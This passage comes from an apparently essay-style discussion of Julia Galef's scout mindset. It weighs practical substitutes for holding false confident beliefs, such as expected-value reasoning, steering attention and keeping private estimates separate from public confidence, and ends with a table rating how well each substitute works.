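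The novelist could also decide at the start to try twenty publishers, then let her confidence fall as the rejections arrive. She would send the book to the same number of publishers, and she would know to take a job in the meantime.

### Getting the benefit without the error

That plan is a substitute, a way to get the benefit of a false belief while keeping an accurate one. Galef argues in *The Scout Mindset* (2021) that people nearly always have such a substitute available. Her "scouts" try to see what is there, while her "soldiers" defend what they already think.

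Galef gives two examples of famous founders who knew their odds were poor. She says Jeff Bezos put Amazon's chance of success at about 30% and warned early investors that they would probably lose their money, and Elon Musk gave SpaceX about a 10% chance. They went ahead because success would be worth so much. These examples show that a person can take an enormous risk, and work on it for years, without expecting to succeed. They don't show that accurate founders do better, because Galef picked two winners to make her point.

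People can also choose what to pay attention to. The climber can look at the ledge where he wants to land instead of the drop without changing his estimate of his chances. But a founder who avoids thinking about failure may stop checking for signs of it. She could reduce that risk by reviewing her sales figures on the first Monday of every month and not looking at them in between.

*Don't Believe Wrong Things* suggests using a doubtful framework as a tool. Its author asks what the psychologist Jordan Peterson would say about a problem, then what Scott Alexander would say, without adopting either man's beliefs. Galef similarly suggests, in her debate with Nielsen, treating an idea as certain for a while. The essay also suggests separating useful behaviour, such as attending religious services, from the belief that usually goes with it. An atheist friend of the author lives in an Orthodox Jewish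 part of Brooklyn, where the rent is low, and takes part in community life.

Finally, people can keep their private estimates separate from the confidence they show in public. Galef distinguishes being sure of a prediction from being at ease with other people, and her 2021 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Scout and Soldier Mindsets (with Julia Galef)*, covered "two different types of confidence". A founder can speak calmly, know her market well and say honestly that the company may fail. But if she thinks the chance of success is 20% and tells investors it is 80%, she is deceiving them, even if she hasn't deceived herself.

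No experiments seem to compare these substitutes directly with sincere false beliefs, so the table gives judgments based on the arguments and evidence so far.

| What confidence might do | Possible substitute | Is sincere belief still needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Get people to take good long shots | Work out the expected value | No |
| Get people to try unfamiliar options | Set aside time or money for experiments | No |
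| Overcome weak will | Deadlines, partners, a fixed number of attempts | Usually not |
| Steady the nerves | Practice, breathing exercises, attention to the task | Perhaps, for some people |
| Persuade others | A calm manner and a good command of the facts | Partly |
| Make the future pleasant to think about | Daydreaming | Mostly |
| Win acceptance from a group of believers | Join in without believing | For people who can't bear to pretend |

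Sincere confidence can show in more than what people say, as it did in the Munich experiment, so its persuasive effect is only partly replaceable. Training and practice might reproduce some of that effect, but nobody knows how much.

The pleasure of expecting success is harder to replace. A founder can imagine selling her company for a billion dollars while knowing that she probably won't, but imagining it is unlikely to cheer her up as much as expecting it would.

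Acceptance depends on the person and the group. A commenter on Brienne's post had hidden his atheism from a hostile father and felt no guilt. He pointed out that other people feel terrible when they lie, and that some of them face serious punishment if they are honest. For them, sincerely holding the group's beliefs may be the only comfortable choice, at least until they can move somewhere more tolerant.
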